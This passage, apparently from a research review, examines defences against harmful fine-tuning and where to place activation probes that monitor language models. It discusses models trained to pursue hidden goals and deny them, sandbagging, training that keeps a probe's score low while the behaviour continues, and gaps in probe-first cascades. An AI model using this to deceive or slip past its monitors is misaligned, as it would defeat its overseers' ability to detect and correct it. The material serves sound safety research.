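If the developer sets a to 0 and b to −1, both layers erase what they receive. Each weight's gradient is a multiple of what the other layer passes on, so both gradients are zero and the attacker's training can't change either weight. Training a real network won't produce exact zeros, so relearning there would probably be slowed rather than prevented.

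### Removing harmful information at every layer

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, developed a defence along these lines for developers who release a model's weights and can't control what happens next. They train the model before release with a loss in three parts:

```
loss = loss on harmless texts
     + α · distance of harmful texts' hidden states from random noise
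     − β · loss on harmful texts
```

Rosati and colleagues apply the noise term to every layer of the network. The last term makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. They report that using only the first and last terms leaves harmful information in the hidden states.

They then attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers, and had a classifier score its answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. After training on 10,000 examples at the highest of three learning rates, the undefended model scored 0.73 and the defended one 0.12. Without the noise term, the defended model scored 0.77. With the full defense, the model could still learn five harmless tasks as well as the original could.

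Rosati and colleagues attribute the protection to "depth", by which they mean how far the method removes harmful information across all layers. To test this, they froze some of the layers while the defence trained and then ran the attacks as usual:

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 attack examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, learning rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
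| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The early layers have to change for the defence to work, because otherwise an attacker can build on intact early states and retrain the rest. Freezing the last 12 layers made little difference, as expected from the data processing inequality if the states at layer 19 contain no harmful information.

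One result doesn't fit a simple account of depth. Freezing layers 20 to 31 gave a score of 0.13 against 10,000 examples, while freezing only layer 31, the last layer, gave 0.67. Chance differences between runs could explain this, since Rosati and colleagues found the method sensitive to its settings. This result makes the smaller differences in the table hard to trust.

The freezing test also varies which weights can learn the defence, while the noise term covers the same layers' states throughout. It supports the narrower conclusion that the change has to begin early. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the stronger claim that training layer by layer ensures suppression across the full depth of the network. Applying the noise term to only some layers, with every weight free to train, would separate the effect of how many layers it covers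 from the effect of their position.

Higher learning rates with more data can still overcome the defence, and so can an attack that uses harmful questions from a different dataset. Harmless training may also weaken it. After the defended model was fine-tuned on one of the harmless tasks, the weakest attack raised its score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 when the attack came first.

### Removing a few directions at three layers

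The methods so far act on whole hidden states. Nadaf instead removed up to four "persona" directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. To find these directions, Nadaf gave the original model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and compared the hidden states. This comparison required no misaligned copy of the model.

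During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Nadaf projected these directions out at every token:

```
h ← h − Q·Qᵀ·h
```

The columns of Q are the directions at that layer, so the edited state has no component along any of them. The same operation removes those directions from the gradient passed back to earlier layers. Nadaf trained with LoRA on seven types of weight matrix and used only the ordinary task loss, so there was no penalty strength to set. He switched the projection off before testing.

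| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Persona directions removed during training | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Random directions removed during training | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed, two epochs | 0.02% | 25.3% |
| Persona directions removed only after training, while answering | 17.7% | 27.9% |
| Persona directions removed from weight updates only | 26.6% | 26.7% |

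The first row comes from 2,100 responses across three training runs. The zero for misalignment is striking because nothing constrained the layers after layer 30, which make up more than a third of the network. Misalignment also didn't return in a second epoch, whereas it did with the layer-20 penalty.

The random control used the same layers and number of directions, but the directions weren't equally important. Four random directions out of 5,120 account for about 0.08% of a state's squared length on average, and the persona directions account for considerably more. A better control would remove unrelated directions that are equally active, but Nadaf didn't run one.

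The larger problem is that the model also stopped giving bad financial advice, the task it was trained on, with its success rate falling from 90% to zero. A harmless fine-tune kept its full score under the same projection, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because Nadaf scored task success on the same alignment scale as misalignment. Anything that makes answers more aligned therefore lowers the success score on a harmful task and raises it on a harmless one.

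Switching off the projection before testing allows another explanation. During training, the layers after 18 received states with no persona component. During testing that component was back, presumably carrying the original model's careful character. The weights may have learned to give bad advice only when the component is missing. Testing with the projection still on would check this, but Nadaf's list of runs includes no such test. If the bad advice reappeared, the later layers would have learned a way around the constraint that doesn't show in normal use.

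The last row of the table shows why a limit on weights can't replace a limit on hidden states. In that run, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream and prevented their updates from writing along the persona directions. But the original weights in those matrices could still write along those directions when their input changed. For example, an update in layer 10 could alter some other direction and cause the original weights in layer 12 to produce the persona component.

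### Related methods that act during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also projects directions out of the hidden states while the model trains. It finds these directions by comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one. According to Nadaf's summary, this reduced misalignment about tenfold, but a developer first has to complete a training run that produces the misaligned model.

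Preventive steering, described earlier, adds a harmful direction during training instead of removing it. This direction is a persona vector, which the developer obtains from a model's hidden states. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the process can be automated and needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

Steering at every layer instead of one also changes the total strength of the steering. The residual stream keeps what each layer adds, so adding the same vector at each of 32 layers can add up to 32 times that vector by the end. A fair comparison has to reduce the strength at each layer so that the totals match. Spreading the steering across layers could still help if later layers cancel part of a single large addition, as they sometimes do in a network whose weights are fixed.

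"Persona Vectors" also tested a penalty on movement along the harmful direction. According to Nadaf, this failed because the model learned to represent the same trait along other directions. Like the layer-20 penalty, this is a reported case of rerouting around a penalty on a small part of the hidden state.

### Matching hidden states at every layer

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, constrained the whole hidden state at every layer. They wanted models to ignore misleading additions to a prompt, such as a user's remark in favour of a wrong answer. Their activation consistency training pairs each such prompt with a clean version and uses the loss

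```
average over layers and shared final tokens of
‖h on altered prompt − original model's h on clean prompt‖²
```

Before training anything, they tested the idea by activation patching in Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on the altered prompt but replaced its hidden states with those from the clean one:

| Layers patched | Answers that avoided sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 only | 65% |
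| All | 86% |

Both patches replace whole states, so the difference between 65% and 86% comes from the number of layers, not the number of directions. Later layers probably don't cause the difference by undoing the patch. If the patch covers the whole prompt, the layers after 20 have access only to clean prompt states, and the first token of the answer is the one the clean prompt would give. But Irpan and colleagues did not patch the answer tokens. When the model processes those tokens, layers 1 to 20 attend to prompt states from before the patch, which still contain the user's remark. Patching every layer removes most of this access to the remark.

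Training achieved less than patching. With the loss at all layers, the same model avoided sycophancy 64.0% of the time. When Irpan and colleagues trained only the second half of the layers, the rate fell to 60.0%, though the model scored slightly higher on general knowledge (60.0% against 58.6%). Both runs trained only the attention blocks. The lower rate suggests that some of the useful changes lie in the first half, but the second run also had fewer weights to train.

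Constraining every layer wasn't always better than constraining only the output. Irpan and colleagues also trained models to give the clean prompt's answer when they received the altered prompt, with no loss on hidden states. This output training did about as well against sycophancy as activation training, which constrained every layer. It did much better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 5.7% of the time after output training and 38.1% after activation training. However, the activation-trained model answered more harmless requests, 88.3% compared with 75.5% for the output-trained model.

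In Gemma 3 4B, output training made the answers to the two prompts more alike but moved their hidden states further apart. Activation training brought the hidden states together but hardly improved the model's predictions of the clean answers. The toy networks showed the same difference between fixing a hidden state and fixing an output.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested a similar constraint against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and penalized the average squared change in the hidden states at every hidden layer. They computed the penalty only on about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers, so the hidden states on medical questions were still free to change.

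They compared this with six other methods, and every one traded success at the medical task against alignment elsewhere. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the output, computed on the same helpful examples, and from direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In a second experiment, training on arithmetic taught a small Gemma model to agree with users' mistakes. The all-layer penalty and the KL penalty both looked promising there, but results varied widely between runs.

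The all-layer penalty did no better, even though it is stricter. If all hidden states match on a text and the output layer is unchanged, the output must match too. But squared distance penalises even changes that barely affect the answer, so the penalty can hold back useful learning without adding protection. It also shares the KL penalty's main gap, because both apply only to the chosen examples.

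### More layers, more directions or more texts

| Method | Layers constrained | Weights trained | What the constraint leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | One | That layer and the two before it | Harmless subjects missing from the ordinary texts |
| Circuit breakers | 10 and 20 | Layers 0 to 20 | Length and most directions on harmful texts |
| Representation noising | All | All layers | Harmful texts unlike those in training |
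| Persona projection | 18, 24 and 30 | LoRA, with ordinary task training | All other directions, and the layers after 30 |
| Activation consistency | All | Attention blocks | Tokens before the shared ending, and the answers |
| All-layer penalty | All | Ordinary fine-tuning | Every text outside the chosen examples |

Constraining more layers and constraining more directions at each layer address different failures. As with the five anchors in CLIP, holding the whole state in place at two layers leaves the layers between them little room to develop a bypass. But if the penalty covers only 20 directions at each layer, the signal can still pass through both in the remaining directions.

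The patching experiment is the clearest evidence here that constraining more layers helps, because it held the directions constant. But it used a fixed network, and the benefit probably came from blocking attention to earlier states. Erasing a property at every layer, as in concept scrubbing, also removes information that later layers rebuild. The freezing tests on representation noising concern the position of trainable weights. Neither the circuit-breaker nor the persona experiments compared their set of layers with a single layer.

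The best evidence on the number of directions is still that penalising 100 latents at layer 20 suppressed more of the returning misalignment than penalising 20 latents. The persona projection shows that the choice of directions matters, since random ones did nothing, but Nadaf didn't vary their number. The projection may have succeeded where the layer-20 penalty failed because it covered more layers, used better directions, or removed a component completely, whereas a penalty only discourages movement. Running the projection at layer 24 alone, and then at all three layers with the same total number of directions, would help separate these explanations.

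### What wider constraints cost

A wider constraint can block the learning that the developer wants. In the most extreme case, the persona projection, the model had no success at the trained task. Azarbal and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off with every method they plotted, though training longer with a KL penalty reduced it.

Methods that push states away from their usual values can also damage the model's output. When an automated attack tried to extract hazardous answers from the unlearned Yi-34B, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. That may be acceptable for a dangerous question, but a harmless question that the method mistakes for a dangerous one also gets gibberish. After circuit-breaker training, Llama-3-8B refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. Irpan and colleagues found that matching states at every token caused instability, so they limited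 the loss to the shared ending.

The amount of computation depends more on the use of a reference model than on the number of layers constrained. Any method that compares hidden states with the original ones has to run the original model or store its states. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the states at all 32 layers come to about 131,000 numbers per token, close to the 128,000 logits that a KL penalty needs. A single layer needs 4,096. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes even RMU as computationally demanding, because it computes gradients over two sets of texts. Yet training circuit breakers took only 20 minutes on one GPU.

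Tuning the loss coefficients can take longer than the training itself. Zou and colleagues used different overall loss strengths for Mistral and Llama, and shifted the weight during training from the loss on harmful texts to the one on ordinary texts. Representation noising has two coefficients, and its results depend heavily on such choices. Irpan and colleagues multiplied their activation loss by 0.0001 because even small gradients from it could change behaviour a lot. When they combined it with output training, the model behaved much as it did with output training alone, perhaps because the small coefficient gave the activation loss too little influence. If each constrained layer has its own coefficient, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of layers. Trying three strengths at each of three layers takes 27 training runs.

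## Where to place a monitor and when to refit it

A penalty on several layers can hold back learning that the developer wants. A monitor avoids this problem because it reads hidden states without changing the weights. But its developer still has to choose which layers it reads, and usually fits it to one version of the model. Both choices limit what its score can show once someone trains the model further.

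### What an unchanged score can't show

Suppose a developer uses a probe at layer 20 of a 32-layer model to flag harmful behaviour. The case against relying on its score has three premises:

1. The probe computes its score from the layer-20 hidden states alone.
2. Those states depend only on the weights of layers 1 to 20 and on the tokens so far.
3. The model's next token also depends on the weights of layers 21 to 32.

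The model's behaviour can therefore change even if the probe's score stays the same on every text. In the earlier notation, the probe reads H and the model outputs g(H). If training replaces g with g′ and leaves the upstream layers alone, H and the score don't change, but the model now outputs g′(H), which can differ from g(H).

There is little to dispute in the premises, which only describe how a transformer computes. It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice. In the worst case, a developer freezes layers 1 to 20, trains the rest on new data, and reruns the probe on a fixed set of test texts. The scores will match the old ones exactly, even if the model now gives harmful answers to every prompt in the set. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, though usually less than the later ones, so the scores would normally change somewhat.

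A changed score doesn't prove much either. On the rotated Llama described earlier, the old probe could fail completely without any change in behaviour.

The argument matters less for a monitor that looks for a property of the text. Suppose the layer-20 states show that a user is asking for a dangerous recipe, and the later layers use this to produce a refusal. If fine-tuning changes the later layers so that the model gives the recipe instead, a probe for dangerous requests still works, because the request is as dangerous as before. A probe meant to predict harmful answers would be wrong, because the same states now lead to different behaviour.

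### Whether complex decisions must start early

One objection is that serious misbehaviour takes too much computation to arise only in the last layers. To sabotage a task without the user noticing, for example, a model has to identify an opportunity, find an action that exploits it and produce a plausible explanation. Each layer can do only a limited amount of computation, so a monitor in the middle layers should detect some of this.

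The experiments on emergent misalignment partly support this. The later layers of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's re-emerged model had not learned enough to produce misaligned answers from the original model's layer-20 states.

But a complex computation can end in a simple step. In the dangerous recipe example, the difficult part is recognising the request in any wording or language, and that part doesn't change. The later layers only have to reverse their response to it, as the second weight did in the two-weight network. Even in models nobody has tampered with, middle layers can favour a different answer from the one the model gives.

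The objection is therefore more convincing for a monitor with one or two layers after it than for one with a dozen. In Yang and Park's city models, a single free layer often couldn't learn the task. But in Billa's experiments, training one of BERT's 12 layers was enough for a sentence task.

Even if a decision begins before layer 20, the probe may not detect it. A linear probe reads one direction out of thousands, and the misalignment that returned despite the layer-20 penalty probably used directions that the penalty didn't cover.

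### Whether generated tokens reveal what later layers do

The other objection is that the "tokens so far" in the second premise depend on the later layers. Layers 21 to 32 help to choose each token of an answer, so by the second token the layer-20 states depend indirectly on the weights of those layers. Over a long answer, a harmful change in those weights should produce harmful text, which the probe can then read.

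Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Telling FIBS* to monitor AI agents. After each step, they add a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answers "No." and "Yes." separately and subtract one probe score from the other. By then, the agent's actions are part of the text that every layer processes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. For a version trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. Including an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation raised this to 0.93. They suspect that the model may not represent itself as having the goal until something in the context brings it up.

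This objection answers much of the argument for long outputs, but the evidence still arrives at least one token late, which is too late if the whole behaviour is a single "Yes". For agents, the delay is often harmless because an action such as deleting a file takes many tokens to write, and the surrounding software can wait for the monitor before carrying it out.

A token also reveals little about how the model chose it. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the hidden state behind it has thousands of numbers. Suppose two models answer the same prompt with the same denial, one truthfully and one not, and differ only in the layers after the probe. Their states up to the probe are then identical at every token, so no probe at that layer can tell the models apart.

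Hollinsworth and colleagues separated true from false denials of the same goal in two of their models, with an AUROC of 0.995. This suggests fine-tuning had changed the states in at least some of the layers they read. Those layers went up to 90% of the network's depth, so the result doesn't show that a probe in the middle would have been enough.

The objection does not help a monitor that reads only the prompt, except in later turns of a conversation, when the prompt includes the model's earlier answers.

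### One layer in the middle of Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes prompt monitors of this kind. Its probes flag requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. The probes in the paper read a single layer, halfway through the network. Kramár and colleagues report no comparison with other layers, and they list the lack of a test against all-layer probes as a limitation.

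The largest gain came from changing how the probe combines tokens. The test included prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of them computer code, and some had a request for a cyberattack added. The overall error in the table is a weighted average over nine test sets, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary prompts.

| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
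|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weights on tokens | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring ten-token window | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

All three probes read the same middle layer. A short request hardly affects an average over a million tokens, but it can dominate a window of ten. The information was available at that layer each time, but the first two probes lost it when they combined the tokens.

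The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the prompt, because Gemini computes the hidden states anyway. Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and otherwise sends the prompt to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. None of these methods solved the problem of deliberate attacks on the monitor.

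### Reading many layers at once

Anthropic's system reads more of the network. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, join the hidden states from several layers into one long vector and apply a linear probe to it:

```
score = w · [h(layer 1), h(layer 2), ...] + c
```

The probe's accuracy fell as it read fewer layers. Reading every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter model uses roughly 16 billion operations to process a token, so the probe adds very little computation.

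The probe looks for harmful content in the whole exchange, including the answer as the model writes it. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average its score over a sliding window of tokens so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. In the full system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate language-model classifier. The two caught partly different things, so together they were more robust than either alone.

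Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It used about an eighth as much compute as a similar two-stage system without probes. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight dangerous test questions.

Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the network's depth, and compared four ways of combining them. Two methods train a separate probe at each layer and average the results. One uses linear probes, and the other uses probes with one hidden layer. Both read only the last token of the answer to the added question. The "early-fusion" probe joins the six states at each token and uses their average and how they vary together across tokens. The "axial" probe is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and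 then across layers.

They trained all four on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for statements that the model had reason to know were false. They then tested them on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a side task. The table gives the share of steps flagged once the side task had begun, with the threshold set so that 1% of innocent steps also raised an alarm:

| Probe | Parameters for Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
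|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over layers | 43,000 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| One hidden layer, averaged over layers | 11.0 million | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Early-fusion | 5.5 million | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | 8.1 million | 61.2% | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the probes that read layers jointly caught about two to four times as many steps as the averaged ones, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the simple linear average did best. The joint probes also read more tokens, so even the Kimi K3 result doesn't isolate the benefit of combining layers. Comparing one-layer and six-layer probes with the same architecture and tokens would measure that benefit more clearly.

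The best probe on the largest Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.987 on this test, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text. Probes can therefore compete with monitors that use much more compute. The probes were still improving with more training data at the largest size tested.

The layer may not be the first thing to adjust. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the choice of layer, the training data or the way of combining tokens. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved AUROC by 0.108, while the best single probe improved it by 0.032.

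All these comparisons measure accuracy on a given version of a model. None of them tests whether a probe still works after further training of the layers that follow it, so they don't show which placement best survives later training.

### What each placement can miss

Earlier experiments in this field suggest where each placement is weak:

| Layers read | What the monitor can miss |
|---|---|
| Early | Meaning that the model has not yet worked out, and changes in almost every layer |
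| Middle | Changes in later layers, including a reversed response to the same states |
| Late | Concepts that fade before the output, and false answers if the probe has learned to follow the answer |
| Several | Directions that the probe gives no weight, and signals that averaging dilutes |

A probe on an early layer is a poor choice for monitoring most behaviour, just as the early layers of Llama 2 were a poor source of steering vectors.

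A probe on a late layer has fewer layers after it that could make changes it misses, but the information it reads there may be less useful, as with Mallen and colleagues' "Bob" prompts and the words that faded before the last layer in recent Claude models.

Reading several layers weakens the argument from the three premises. If a probe reads layers 20 and 32, a change in the layers between them will usually alter part of its input. But the change may lie in directions that don't affect the probe's score. Averaging scores from separate layer probes can also hide a change. If one of six scores rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the others stay the same, the average rises by only 0.13, which may not be enough to trigger an alarm.

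A monitor on the output text covers some of these gaps, because the text depends on every layer. Pairing a middle-layer probe with a text classifier is therefore sensible, and cases where the two disagree are worth investigating.

Both companies' cascades use this pairing only in part. They run the probe first, and an exchange that it confidently scores as harmless never reaches the text classifier. If later training made the monitored model's answers harmful while the probe's scores stayed low, the classifier would not receive those answers. Sending it a random sample of low-scoring exchanges would partly fix this. A sample of one in a thousand would add little computation and should eventually reveal a common failure, though it could easily miss a rare one.

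### Training against a frozen or refitted probe

A probe can also go wrong when its own layer changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this under demanding conditions by using probes as the only signal for making models safer. At each step, the model writes answers, probes score the hidden states, and training lowers the scores:

```
loss = probe loss + β · KL(original model, trained model)
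```

The KL term covers only ordinary instructions and limits damage to the model's general abilities. Every layer had trainable LoRA matrices.

For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They measured behaviour with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how much an answer would help someone trying to do harm. With the probes frozen, the probe loss fell to zero but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have concluded that the training had worked.

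In other runs, they refitted the probes after every training step on the current model's hidden states, and harmfulness fell substantially. The linear probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° during training, so the final direction could be unrelated to the initial one. Fitting new probes from scratch at each step worked about as well as updating the old ones, so the benefit came from using current hidden states.

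Training against refitted probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, its score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Its general abilities did not decline.

The harmfulness scores make the results look cleaner than they are. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of requests. They often reinterpreted a request as something harmless, as when Llama answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Many other answers were broken text, especially from Mistral. The probes penalised harmful states but did not specify what a good answer should look like.

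After training, the researchers fitted fresh linear probes to see whether the two properties were still readable. The table gives the AUROC on new examples from the probes' own datasets:

| Model and property | Before training | After training against one linear probe | After training against 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
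| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Newly trained probes also worked on the models trained against frozen probes, so the information was still there and only the old probes had stopped detecting it reliably.

Each of these figures comes from the layer that gave the best result, so a monitor fixed at one layer might do worse. Harmfulness stayed readable in most layers, but some later ones became harder to read when the researchers refitted the training probes from scratch. The dishonesty probes also did much worse on the honesty test itself, with an AUROC of 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after.

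The better readings for dishonesty don't show where to put a probe, because more than depth differed between the two sets of probes. The harmfulness probes read only layer 19, while the dishonesty probes read layers 20 to 35 of a different, larger model. The property and the data also differed. Training one model several times, with the same probe at a different layer each time, would test the effect of depth.

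Training also put little pressure on the later layers to develop a bypass. In the harmfulness runs, the layers after 19 received no gradient from the probe loss, only from the KL term, which pulled them towards the original model. Nothing in the loss rewarded harmful answers. The layer-20 penalty had more to counteract, because the financial data kept pushing every layer towards bad advice.

### Held-out probes in a toxicity experiment

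*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) came closer to that harder case. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, and kept two probes out of training to test whether those probes would still work afterwards. They also fitted two new probes at the end. All the probes read layer 20, which had performed best on validation data.

In their main method, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the probe was used to select the least and most toxic replies. Direct preference optimization then trained the model to favour the least toxic reply over the most toxic. The probe only labelled the replies. The loss depended on the model's output probabilities, so its gradient reached every layer. For comparison, another run used a text classifier to label the replies.

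| Labels from | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. Surprisingly, the probes worked least well after the run that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on the probe's preferences helps preserve the features the probe reads. Each condition had only one training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies.

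In their other method, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's score to the loss. This resembles the layer-20 penalty, since fine-tuning on the comments updates every layer while the probe's gradient stops at layer 20. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the probe and to 35% with it. New probes still scored 0.957 to 0.973, so toxicity remained readable, but the penalty had barely reduced toxic replies.

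The small benefit could mean that the later layers learned to produce toxic text by themselves, that earlier layers used other directions, or that the penalty was too weak. Freezing the later layers would have helped separate these explanations, but Wehner and Fritz didn't do this. Holding out probes at the same layer doesn't help, because they read the same activations as the original probe.

### When a new probe is needed

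*The Obfuscation Atlas* found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a fixed probe stale even when the probe isn't used in training. Training can also produce a model that keeps a monitor's score low while continuing the unwanted behaviour.

A developer should therefore test a probe again after any training that changes the layers it reads or those before them. The simplest test is to run the old probe on a set of labelled texts and count the alarms at the threshold in use. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so it isn't enough by itself. If every score drops by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but harmful texts may no longer reach the threshold.

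The labels used for refitting determine which kind of drift the new probe can correct for. In the experiments with refitted probes, the researchers reused the original texts and labels and updated only the hidden states, which corrects for representation drift. But if only the layers after the probe have changed, the hidden states on those texts are the same as before, and refitting will produce the old probe.

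To track downstream drift, a probe needs labels based on what the new model does. The developer can run the new model on a set of prompts, label each prompt by whether the answer was harmful, and train the probe on the hidden states that led to those answers. The probe can then learn to flag states that used to lead to refusal but now lead to compliance. This works only if the probe can separate those states from harmless ones and the developer can collect enough harmful answers to train it, which may be hard if the behaviour is rare.

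The developer can also measure downstream drift directly with the cross-model patching described earlier, which feeds the old model's layer-20 states to the new model's later layers. If the resulting outputs differ greatly from the old model's, the probe's scores may no longer mean what they did, even if every score is unchanged. The test requires both versions of the model, so an outside auditor who receives only the new one can't run it.
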